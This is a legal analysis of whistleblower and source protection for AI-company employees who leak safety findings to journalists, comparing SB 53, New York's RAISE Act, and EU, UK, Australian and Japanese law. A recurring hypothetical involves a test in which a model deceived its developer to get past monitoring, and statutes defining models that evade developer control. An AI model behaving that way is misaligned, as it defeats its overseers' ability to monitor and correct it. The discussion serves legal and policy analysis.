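### The European Media Freedom Act

Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, forbids EU countries from forcing media organisations or their editorial staff to disclose information that could identify a source. It also protects people who may know the source through a regular or professional relationship with the organisation, such as an IT contractor. The authorities also may not detain or search journalists, or put them under surveillance, to get the information.

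Authorities can override these protections if national or EU law provides for the measure, an overriding reason of public interest justifies it in the particular case, and it is proportionate. A judge or another independent authority must approve the measure beforehand or, in urgent cases, afterwards. This should prevent demands like the one the Romanian data protection authority made directly to RISE Project to name its sources. The Act sets stricter conditions for spyware, which authorities may use only to investigate certain serious offences. These include computer-related crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, so version B or C could qualify in some countries. The Act does not change governments' responsibility for national security.

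Source protection still depends heavily on national practice, as a French case shows. In December 2024 about ten police officers arrested the journalist Philippe Miller in a Paris café, where he was with a source, and took his computer, phone and notebook. A 2010 law lets the authorities interfere with source protection only for an overriding public interest, and only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate, but its safeguards for seizures covered only a journalist's home, workplace and professional vehicles. On 17 March 2026 the Cour de cassation extended those safeguards to seizures anywhere, according to SNJ's *La Cour de cassation étend la protection du secret des sources* (2026), a statement by the journalists' union that supported him.

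The ruling did not get Miller his equipment back. The judge had taken thirteen days to review the seizure, though the law allows five, and had not considered whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough. SNJ complained that the Cour de cassation accepted both the delay and the omission. Fifteen months after the arrest, the police still had his devices. The ruling also came too late to protect the person at his table, whom the police had already seen. It could only help other sources named in the notebook or on the phone.

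## Whistleblower statutes and disclosure to the press

A public interest defence helps an engineer whom the company has already sued, but the company is more likely to dismiss the engineer. Whistleblower statutes forbid employers to dismiss or otherwise retaliate against people who make protected disclosures. Most of these statutes list who may receive a disclosure, and no American statute or bill written for AI companies lists journalists. The EU, the UK, Australia and Japan protect some disclosures to the press, usually when an earlier report has failed or the danger is urgent. All of these laws protect workers, so they help publishers only indirectly, by making sources feel safer talking.

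### American employees who talk to reporters

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only by government employees. Private employees depend on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off some overnight flights to save money. The government later dismissed him, but the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure.

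In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two auditors lost their case against Boeing, which had dismissed them after they spoke to a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in its controls over its financial computer systems. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud to federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor. The auditors argued that a newspaper story could bring the information to Congress, but the federal appeals court that covers California held that the Act protects only reports made to the recipients it lists. A court would probably read the newer AI statutes, which also list their recipients, in the same way.

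### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples that January, though the number has probably grown.

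The new protection applies to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI points out that this could include everyone who works on information security or only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophes, and that a court may have to decide. The law leaves out contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility.

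A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety if it results from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

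LawAI's main objection is that nobody can calculate such a risk with confidence, so the threshold will discourage people from reporting. The wording also oddly excludes a model that could kill hundreds of people in separate incidents, and any cyberattack that a person directs, however large.

The California law protects disclosures to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. None of these categories covers a newspaper, although Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the law as protecting employees who "warn the public". LawAI doubts that "federal authority" even includes members of Congress.

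Employees who are not "covered" still have section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct to the government or within the company. SB 53 makes this older law more useful by placing new legal duties on companies. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that a published safety claim is false can therefore report it to the Attorney General.

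An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. The court can order the company to stop retaliating, and an appeal does not suspend that order. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, whereas fines for other breaches of SB 53 can reach a million dollars.

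Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Employees would find it very difficult to win such a dispute without the company's records, so it matters who bears the burden of proof. SB 53's rule on this favours employees, but it might not have applied to her because harm to children from a chatbot does not fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

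Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update those who use it every month and inform directors every quarter. Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and retaliated against them. LawAI notes that the law does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

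### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill protected employees and contractors who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general, but the final law has no such section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal to the March amendment, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says it happened earlier. According to MultiState, the office of the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, explained the removal by saying it believed state labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

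Section 740 of the New York Labor Law, set out in full in the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, covers former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and does not require a minimum number of victims or a violation of law. Employees must usually tell a supervisor before reporting outside the company, but not if they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. An engineer whose managers saw a bad test result and released the model anyway would fit this exception well.

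Only disclosures to a supervisor or a "public body" are protected, and "public body" includes any member or employee of Congress or a state legislature. A New York engineer could therefore brief a senator's staff, and the senator could raise the matter in public. Giving the same information to a reporter would not be protected.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds one recipient, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the bill text, members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the office. The office must review developers' reports and "may" review the public's. The state's freedom of information law does not apply to any of these reports, so a journalist could not obtain the engineer's report by asking the office for it.

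### Bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report a breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if it breaks no law. The report would have to go to federal authorities, Congress or someone responsible inside the company.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment stronger than the original, partly because it expressly covers contractors. They also praise the whistleblower provisions in a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, but with more reservations. All three proposals would require only a reasonable belief and would bar companies from using agreements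 signed in advance to force disputes into arbitration. The limit on arbitration would help the press indirectly, since a retaliation case in open court can put facts on the public record.

None of the three appeared to have become law by early December 2026. According to *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, a summary by the trade association ASA, the House had passed its version of the defence bill, the Senate planned to take up its own in the autumn, and a vote on a compromise was likely only after the November elections. Grassley's separate bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Federal legislation could also weaken existing protections, because the White House, as Cooley notes, has urged Congress to override state AI laws.

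### The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer for helping them. It covers breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety and data protection, including conduct that is formally lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. Whistleblowers need only reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and within the directive's scope.

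Until 2 August 2026, an AI employee had to fit a safety concern into one of those fields. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act now applies the directive to breaches of the Act itself. The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, test the models and report serious incidents. It presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count as systemic. Employees can report to their company, a national authority or the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.

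Under Article 15 of the directive, a person who goes public keeps their protection in any of these situations:

- They reported to an authority, whether or not they told the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The deadline is normally three months, or six in justified cases.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
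- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

Article 15 also allows more generous national rules on talking to the press. Sweden's constitution has long protected people who give information to journalists, though mainly against public employers.

Article 21 releases a whistleblower who meets these conditions from liability for the disclosure. They can ask a court to dismiss claims for breach of secrecy or data protection rules, or for disclosure of trade secrets, and a non-disclosure agreement cannot be used against them. If their employer penalises them, it must prove that it did so for reasons other than the disclosure. Article 21 protects a source against more kinds of claim than any other law discussed so far.

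The whistleblower must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, which the EU's trade secrets directive does not require. Article 21 also does not excuse how they got the information if that was a criminal offence in its own right.

### Sections 43B, 43G and 43H in the United Kingdom

The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects "workers", which includes employees, agency staff and some contractors. Section 43B covers disclosures that they reasonably believe are in the public interest and tend to show one of several failures, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger need not involve anything illegal. According to *In the Public Interest* (2021), by Rogers, Price and colleagues, barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, tribunals assessing the public interest consider how many people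 are affected, whether the wrongdoing was deliberate and how prominent the employer is.

Other sections set stricter conditions the further the information travels from the company. Disclosures to journalists usually fall under section 43G. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not act for personal gain. The worker must also meet one of three conditions: they have already told the employer or an official regulator, they reasonably believe the employer will punish them for telling either one, or no suitable regulator exists and the employer would probably hide the evidence. Finally, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal considers the seriousness of the failure, what the employer did about any earlier report, and whether the leak breaks a duty of confidence that the employer owes to someone else. This last factor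 would count against the engineer, whose report contains users' conversations.

Section 43H drops the three conditions if the failure is "exceptionally serious". Tribunals decide this objectively, so a sincere belief that the failure is that serious is not enough. Rogers and colleagues give two examples of disclosures that succeeded, one about the trafficking of women and girls and one about asbestos at National Trust properties. The disclosure must still be reasonable, and tribunals pay particular attention to who received it. When Parliament debated the provision, the minister gave "going straight to the press" as an example of acting wholly unreasonably where a less damaging way existed.

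Tribunals have sometimes accepted disclosure to the press. In one case a National Health Service worker wrote a satirical open letter to the prime minister about a shortage of hospital beds, and in another a worker went on television to defend a colleague. Rogers and colleagues point out that neither case involved much confidential information. An internal AI safety report is very different in that respect, so these rulings offer limited help to an engineer who gives one to a journalist.

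### Australia and Japan

Since 2019, Australia's Corporations Act 2001 has protected officers, employees, suppliers and their relatives who disclose misconduct or information that "represents a danger to the public", even if no law has been broken. They must first report to a regulator, normally the Australian Securities and Investments Commission. If 90 days pass and they have no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone is acting on the report, they can give written notice and then tell a journalist or a member of parliament. The 90-day wait does not apply if there is a substantial and imminent danger to health, safety or the environment. In both cases, they may disclose only as much as the recipient needs to understand the problem. The Act protects them from civil and criminal liability for the disclosure. Its definition of a journalist requires professional work for a news organisation,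 so the writer of an amateur newsletter might not qualify.

Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act lets a worker report to anyone who needs to know in order to prevent harm, which can include the press. The worker needs reasonable grounds and one further justification, such as fear of dismissal, a likely cover-up, an imminent danger to life, or an employer that has not begun an investigation within 20 days of a written report. Amendments that took effect on 1 December 2026 extend the law to freelancers and forbid companies to search for a whistleblower without good reason. They also create criminal penalties for employers and a presumption that a dismissal within a year of the report is retaliation. The Act covers only conduct that can lead to penalties under a long list of statutes. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties, so an AI worker would have to connect the danger to another law.

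| Law and status | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Is telling a journalist protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authority, company | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) and Labor Law section 740 (in force) | Employees, former employees, contractors, under section 740 only | Illegal conduct; substantial and specific danger | Supervisor or public body | No |
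| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI workers | Illegal conduct; substantial and specific danger | Company, federal authorities, Congress | No |
| Defence bill amendment (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Nearly the same as the Act above | Nearly the same | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | AI workers | AI risks, on terms that could still change | Company and government | No sign of it |
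| EU directive with the AI Act (in force) | Almost anyone with a working relationship | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Company, authority, public | Yes, under Article 15 |
| UK, Employment Rights Act (in force) | Workers | Illegal conduct; danger to any individual | Company, regulator, others | Yes, under sections 43G and 43H |
| Australia, Corporations Act (in force) | Staff, suppliers, relatives | Misconduct; danger to the public | Regulator, then journalist or parliamentarian | Yes, after 90 days or in an emergency |
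| Japan, amended Act (in force) | Workers and freelancers | Conduct punishable under listed laws | Company, authority, others who can prevent harm | Yes, with a further justification |

### The engineer under three statutes

Suppose that the hypothetical engineer in version A works on model testing and gives the reporter the test report, which the engineer is authorised to access. The engineer is probably a covered employee under SB 53, but the statute does not protect disclosures to journalists, so the company can dismiss the engineer for the disclosure.

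Even a report to California's Attorney General might fail. SB 53 treats a model deceiving its developer to get past monitoring as a critical safety incident, but the definition in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Because the engineer's evidence comes from a test, they would have to argue that the model poses a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on the scale the law requires. It would be safer to look for a false statement by the company, such as a published claim that its monitoring worked. The engineer could report that claim as a breach of SB 53 and avoid the question of how many people might die.

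In the EU, the engineer must first identify a breach. No rule forbade the release itself, but the AI Act requires the company to reduce systemic risks, and a known monitoring failure that nobody fixed gives the engineer reasonable grounds to suspect that it did not. If the engineer tells the AI Office and hears of no appropriate action for three months, they can go to the press and rely on Article 21 against almost every claim the company might bring. If they go to the press on the day of the test, they need reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or manifest danger, and a single test result may not provide them. Publishing the technical passage would be a problem on either route, since it is not needed to reveal the breach.

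In the UK the engineer can rely on a danger to just one person, rather than on a breach, but the danger must be likely. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a dispute about a future breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal read "likely" in section 43B to mean more probable than not. If tribunals apply the same reading to safety, a small chance of an enormous disaster would not qualify, which is the opposite of the Californian rule. The engineer would do better to argue that users are already relying on monitoring that does not work. If a tribunal accepted this, an engineer who had warned the company and seen it release the model anyway would have a good case under section 43G.

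The engineer therefore loses protection for the same leak in California, whatever they did beforehand. In London and Paris, the result depends largely on whether they reported the concern before leaking it. British law also gives the engineer less protection than EU law does, even when the disclosure qualifies. It makes the dismissal unfair and the confidentiality clause void, but the engineer still needs the judge-made public interest defence if the company sues for breach of confidence.

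The borrowed login in version B weakens the engineer's position under all three statutes. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher had broken into his school's computer system to prove that it was insecure, then told the headmaster. The Court of Appeal held that the school could discipline him for the break-in because the statute protected only the disclosure. A Californian company would similarly say that it dismissed the engineer for using a colleague's account. In the EU, Article 21 would still cover the disclosure, but it would not cover the unauthorised access if national law makes such access a crime. The hacker in version C has no working relationship with the company, so none of the three statutes applies.

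### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what happens to people who come forward. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and press reports. Where the sources lacked information, they gave a range, such as 57 to 67 per cent, with the lower figure counting only confirmed cases.

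Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases. Between 20 and 30 per cent of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent but helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. At least 87 per cent seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge. Such mixed motives are a problem for engineers in countries whose laws examine motive.

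Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent had done so by their last report. This fits the European and Australian laws, under which people are expected to start with an official channel and move outwards if it fails. The figures do not show how often whistleblowers chose the press, because they combine reports to regulators with reports to journalists.

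Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and all four had leaked to journalists or publishers: Thomas Tamm to The New York Times, the anonymous source of the Panama Papers to a German newspaper, Chelsea Manning to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner to The Intercept. All four were anonymous at first, but investigators later identified Manning and Winner. Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they support the view that anonymity is an unreliable substitute for legal protection.

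Beri and Baker acknowledge their study's weaknesses. It includes only famous cases in which the person exposed something, so it omits people whose reports had no effect and people who stayed silent. Famous whistleblowers are less likely to be anonymous, and they may also have suffered more than most, since retaliation makes a case more newsworthy. Nearly half of the cases involved governments, where different laws apply. The retaliation figures are therefore a poor guide to an AI engineer's own risk, though the engineer can reasonably conclude that retaliation is common among people whose disclosures matter.

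### Press or regulator

The best argument for protecting only reports to officials is that they can investigate a danger without destroying the secret. The immunity in American trade secret law rests on this idea. An official can demand the rest of the test data and ask the company to explain it, whereas a reporter may have only one document and little time. A regulator can also close the file if the whistleblower has misunderstood the result, but a newspaper cannot undo publication.

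Insiders can also misjudge how serious a problem is. Beth Grossman, one of the Doughty Street barristers, observed that people who have worked on one issue for years are quicker than outsiders to call a failure exceptionally serious. This concern is fair for AI safety staff, whose job is to imagine disasters. But they also understand the tests better than anyone else, and tribunals give weight to expertise when assessing whether a belief was reasonable.

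The usual reply is that reporting to a regulator achieves little if the regulator has no power to act. In California, for example, LawAI finds that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change their behaviour. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and no federal body has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. An engineer there who reports a danger that involves no lawbreaking may do everything the statute allows without reaching anyone able to act on it.

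Regulators may also lack the staff or the will to act on reports. The SEC's whistleblower office, which Beri and Baker treat as a model, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and has between 30 and 50 employees. Most tips are unhelpful, so these figures do not prove neglect, but a useful one could easily be delayed. At least 40 per cent of the whistleblowers in the study doubted that anyone would act on their report. Political pressure could also delay action by an office that depends on a government eager to attract AI companies.

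Even a stronger regulator might not warn the model's users. New York exempts what the office is told from its freedom of information law, so the public may never learn of it, even if the office decides to do nothing. Publicity can also prompt a company to act when its internal checks have failed, as Meta's response to Reuters' questions about its chatbot rules suggests.

The strength of the regulator-only position therefore depends on the regulator. The position is more convincing in the EU than in California. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and restrict or withdraw a model. An engineer in Paris has good reason to try the AI Office first. But EU law does not rely on the regulator alone, because an official who ignores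 the engineer's report knows that the engineer may lawfully take it to a newspaper after three months.

Because a company may release several models in a year, a warning delayed by the three-month deadline could concern a product that users have already left. The delay also gives the company time to investigate who complained. The exceptions for urgent danger reduce the first problem, but to use them the engineer has to guess how a judge will later assess the danger. If the guess is wrong, the engineer could lose both their job and their defence against the company's claims.

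## Proposals for reform

Most proposals to protect sources and publishers better deal with one kind of claim and leave the company free to bring another.

### A safety exception to trade secret law

The law review article *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* argues for a narrow right for employees, lawyers and others to reveal a trade secret when people's health or safety depends on it. *Into Uncharted Waters*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, similarly argues that the law overprotects AI companies' secrets and blocks access to safety information. It notes that TRIPS, the main international agreement on intellectual property, has no clear framework of exceptions for trade secrets, which probably leaves countries room to write their own.

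In the United States, Congress could extend section 1833(b), the immunity for people who report to officials or lawyers in confidence, to people who report to journalists. Because the immunity covers only suspected violations of law and the release of the model was lawful, Congress would also have to cover dangers that break no law. It would have to drop the confidentiality requirement for disclosures to the press and protect the company that owns the newspaper as well as individuals. The engineer in version A, who had the report for work, would then be safe from a trade secret claim over the safety finding. The AI company could still sue for breach of contract, and using the borrowed login in version B would remain unprotected.

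Peter Menell's *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* originally proposed disclosing secrets to a "trusted intermediary" who can act on them without spreading them. Extending the exception to the press would abandon that idea, so supporters have to argue that telling users about a problem is sometimes the way to remedy it.

Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, expect public interest exceptions to trade secret law to cause "uncertainty, over-inclusion and ineffectiveness". They discuss the public's right to information about AI, but their objection also applies to leaks. Almost any technical document at a frontier AI company is somewhat relevant to safety, so a departing employee could use the exception to justify taking whatever a rival wanted. Lawmakers could address this by protecting only what is reasonably necessary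 to reveal the danger, as Australia's whistleblower law does. That would exclude the technical passage in the engineer's report. It would not remove the uncertainty, because the engineer would still have to guess what a judge would consider necessary.

American companies could also object under the Fifth Amendment, which protects trade secrets as property, and demand compensation for a taking if a law destroyed the secrets' value. A company's case is stronger if it had good reason to expect secrecy, which is partly why Lawfare recommends adding a public interest exception to AI transparency bills that exempt all trade secrets. In the *Monsanto* case on pesticide data, the Supreme Court found no taking of data the company submitted after Congress gave notice that the government could disclose them. An exception passed now would therefore be easier to defend when applied to reports written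 after it passed.

A defence for leakers would also not force any company to publish anything, so the objection is weaker here than against a disclosure law. Even against such a law, the objection has not succeeded so far. Lawfare reports that in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law on training data because xAI had not shown that the high-level disclosures the law required threatened any trade secrets. xAI appealed.

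### A general public interest defence

A broader reform would create a single defence against every claim or charge that a leak can lead to. The most developed model comes from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales and reviewed the Official Secrets Acts at the government's request. In 2017, however, it provisionally concluded that the difficulties of a public interest defence outweighed the benefits. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Any reform to the law on official secrets must provide robust protection* (2017) disagreed and called for a defence covering everyone engaged in public interest journalism, including sources.

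The Law Commission had come to support a public interest defence by the time it published its final report, *Protection of Official Data*, in September 2020. The report recommends that anyone charged with unauthorised disclosure under the Official Secrets Act 1989, including journalists, be found not guilty if the disclosure was in the public interest. Both the subject matter and the manner of disclosure would have to meet that test, according to The Independent's *Public interest defence must be created for leakers violating Official Secrets Act*.

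The Commission also wanted to make some prosecutions easier by removing the need to prove that a public servant's leak caused damage. The government adopted many of its recommendations on espionage in the National Security Act 2023, but not the public interest defence. Proctor and Basha report in *'Dated' Official Secrets Act must now include public interest defence* that the Home Office's main reason for omitting it was that the law targets espionage by foreign powers, not whistleblowing. That is a poor reason to deny a defence to an engineer who gives a safety report to a newspaper.

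Official secrets law would not normally apply to the engineer's report, so Parliament would have to extend the defence to trade secrets, contracts and computer misuse. The outcome would change most in Version B, because the Computer Misuse Act has no public interest defence and the reform now under discussion would help only security researchers. In all three versions, a court would probably accept that the subject matter was of public interest and concentrate on how the engineer obtained and disclosed the information. Using a colleague's login and copying users' conversations would count against the engineer, while warning managers first and removing names would help.

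The most serious objection is that people need to know before they leak whether the law protects them, and under a defence this broad they cannot know. The Commission declined to define the public interest, which it regarded as a political question for government and Parliament. Its test also depends on whether the disclosure really was in the public interest, so an engineer who reasonably thought a model was dangerous could be convicted if later tests showed it was safe.

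Parliament could reduce this problem by basing the defence instead on whether the defendant reasonably believed that the disclosure was in the public interest, as the journalism defence in section 170 of the Data Protection Act does. It could also list the factors that courts should consider. The engineer would still face some uncertainty, but could prepare for the test by keeping a record of warnings, advice and the reasons for including each part of the file.

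### A responsible publication test

Australian defamation law has a defence of this kind, which shows how courts might apply a reasonable belief test to publishers. Section 29A of the New South Wales Defamation Act, introduced in 2021, protects a publication if it concerns an issue of public interest and the publisher reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. The defence first succeeded at trial in the Federal Court of Australia, in *Al Muderis v Nine Network Australia Pty Limited* (2025).

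Munjed Al Muderis is a celebrated surgeon who attaches artificial limbs directly to amputees' bones. In September 2022 the television programme *60 Minutes* and two newspapers reported that he had misled some patients about risks and neglected their care after surgery. He sued, alleging 75 defamatory meanings. Justice Wendy Abraham accepted that the journalists believed the public had a critically incomplete picture of his practice, and found that belief reasonable. She held that flaws in a report do not necessarily defeat the public interest defence.

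According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *How far does the public interest defence reach?*, the journalists spoke to about 76 sources and checked their accounts against documents. They put the allegations to the surgeon, included the substance of his answers, and left out claims they considered unsupported. The same defence failed in *Russell v Australian Broadcasting Corporation* (2023), an earlier case over allegations about Australian soldiers in Afghanistan. UTS (2025) explains that the broadcaster overstated what its main source had said and did not follow up with people who might have verified important claims.

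Under a similar test for leaks, a court would consider whether the publisher of the engineer's report had authenticated it, asked independent experts what the result meant, included the company's answer and withheld whatever readers did not need. A newspaper could do all of this in versions A and C. In version B, a court would also have to consider whether the reporter encouraged the use of the colleague's login. The test suits a publisher better than the engineer, who cannot interview dozens of people without revealing the plan to leak. For sources, courts should consider any earlier warnings they gave and how much material they took.

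The Australian case is limited evidence that the test works. Defamation concerns damage to reputation, often from allegations that the publisher cannot prove, whereas leaked information may be accurate but secret. The publishers also won on a truth defence, so it is unclear whether the public interest defence can succeed on its own. Al Muderis has appealed, partly over whose belief counts when several people contribute to a story and over rulings that protected confidential sources.

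The trial took 65 days and reportedly cost about 19 million Australian dollars. A small newsletter could follow good practice at every step and still run out of money before a judge confirmed that it had done so.

If a new defence requires or rewards asking the company for comment, it should also stop the company from using its reply as proof that the reporter knew the leaked material was confidential.

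### Who counts as a journalist

One objection to a defence for journalists is that anyone can claim to be one. A consultant for a rival developer could publish a technical passage from a leaked document on a blog and call it reporting. But a definition based on employment would exclude freelancers and newsletter writers, and perhaps researchers at safety organisations, who may understand an AI test report better than most newspaper staff.

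The Law Commission avoided the question of who should qualify by offering its defence to anyone. European anti-SLAPP law similarly protects any person or organisation that takes part in public debate, and its preamble mentions bloggers and people who publish their own work. Section 29A is also open to people outside the traditional media.

If the defence is open to everyone, its conditions have to rule out abuse. The consultant would have trouble explaining why the public needed the technical passage, or why the blog had not approached the company. An engineer who posted the entire report online without reading it would fail for similar reasons. An engineer who published only the safety finding, and explained what the test could not show, could qualify without involving a newspaper.

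Judges may still mistake the habits of large newsrooms for responsible conduct. In *O'Grady*, the case about leaked details of an unreleased Apple product, the judges declined to decide what counts as legitimate journalism, but any test of conduct brings judges closer to that question. They can reduce the risk by asking what a careful publisher with the same resources would have done. A one-person newsletter should not need 76 sources if it has a genuine document and two independent experts.

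### Confidentiality clauses and the Right to Warn

The 2024 open letter from AI company staff, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked companies for four commitments. The first was not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*. The second was to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The third was to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. The fourth was not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

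These proposals are requests to companies, which can refuse them or later change their minds. A legislature could turn them into law by making confidentiality clauses unenforceable against safety disclosures that meet the same conditions. Britain's section 43J already does something similar for protected disclosures, and California does so for information about unlawful acts at work. The new rule would have to cover dangers that involve no unlawful act.

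Under such a rule, the engineer in version A could criticise the release publicly from the start, but could normally hand over the report only after the anonymous process had failed. The letter's signatories wanted staff to remain free to go public where no adequate process existed. This exception gives companies a good reason to set up an adequate process.

The letter is less clear about trade secrets. It protects them when employees raise concerns publicly, but its last commitment refers to confidential information in general. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, defines a trade secret as information about how a system works that another organisation could use to copy it, harming the company's competitive position. He says confidential information also includes internal discussions and safety measures that give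 no competitive advantage. A law could use this distinction to protect the technical passage while permitting disclosure of the finding that the model evaded monitoring.

Companies would object that staff would stop writing frankly if their reports might reach a newspaper, or that managers would restrict test results to a few trusted people. This is a serious concern, because either reaction would make safety work worse. However, a company can usually prevent publication by dealing with the warning it receives beforehand. A company that hid test results from its own safety staff would also struggle to convince regulators that it was managing the risk.

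A law on confidentiality clauses would not stop claims that do not depend on a contract, such as trade secret claims or the English claim for breach of confidence. It would also achieve little if a private arbitrator could decide whether it applied, so it should let employees take these disputes to court, as the pending federal whistleblower bills would.

Dismissal is a separate problem, particularly if the company punishes the wrong person. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* proposes extending protection from retaliation to employees whose employer merely believes they are whistleblowers. In version B, that could help the colleague whose login appears in the company's records.

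### Protection against SLAPPs

None of these defences helps a publisher who cannot afford to reach trial. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024) tries to stop SLAPPs, lawsuits meant to silence critics. It covers statements and activities on matters of public interest, including safety, and expressly aims to protect whistleblowers as well as journalists. The claimant has to substantiate the claim, and courts can dismiss it at the earliest possible stage if it is manifestly unfounded. Courts can also require the claimant to provide security for costs. If the suit is abusive, they can order the claimant to pay a penalty and the defendant's full legal costs, unless those costs are excessive.

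The directive has rules for lawsuits brought outside the EU, which matter because most frontier AI companies are American. If a company won an abusive case in California against a newsletter in Lyon, French courts would have to refuse to enforce the judgment. The newsletter could also sue the company in France for its losses and costs.

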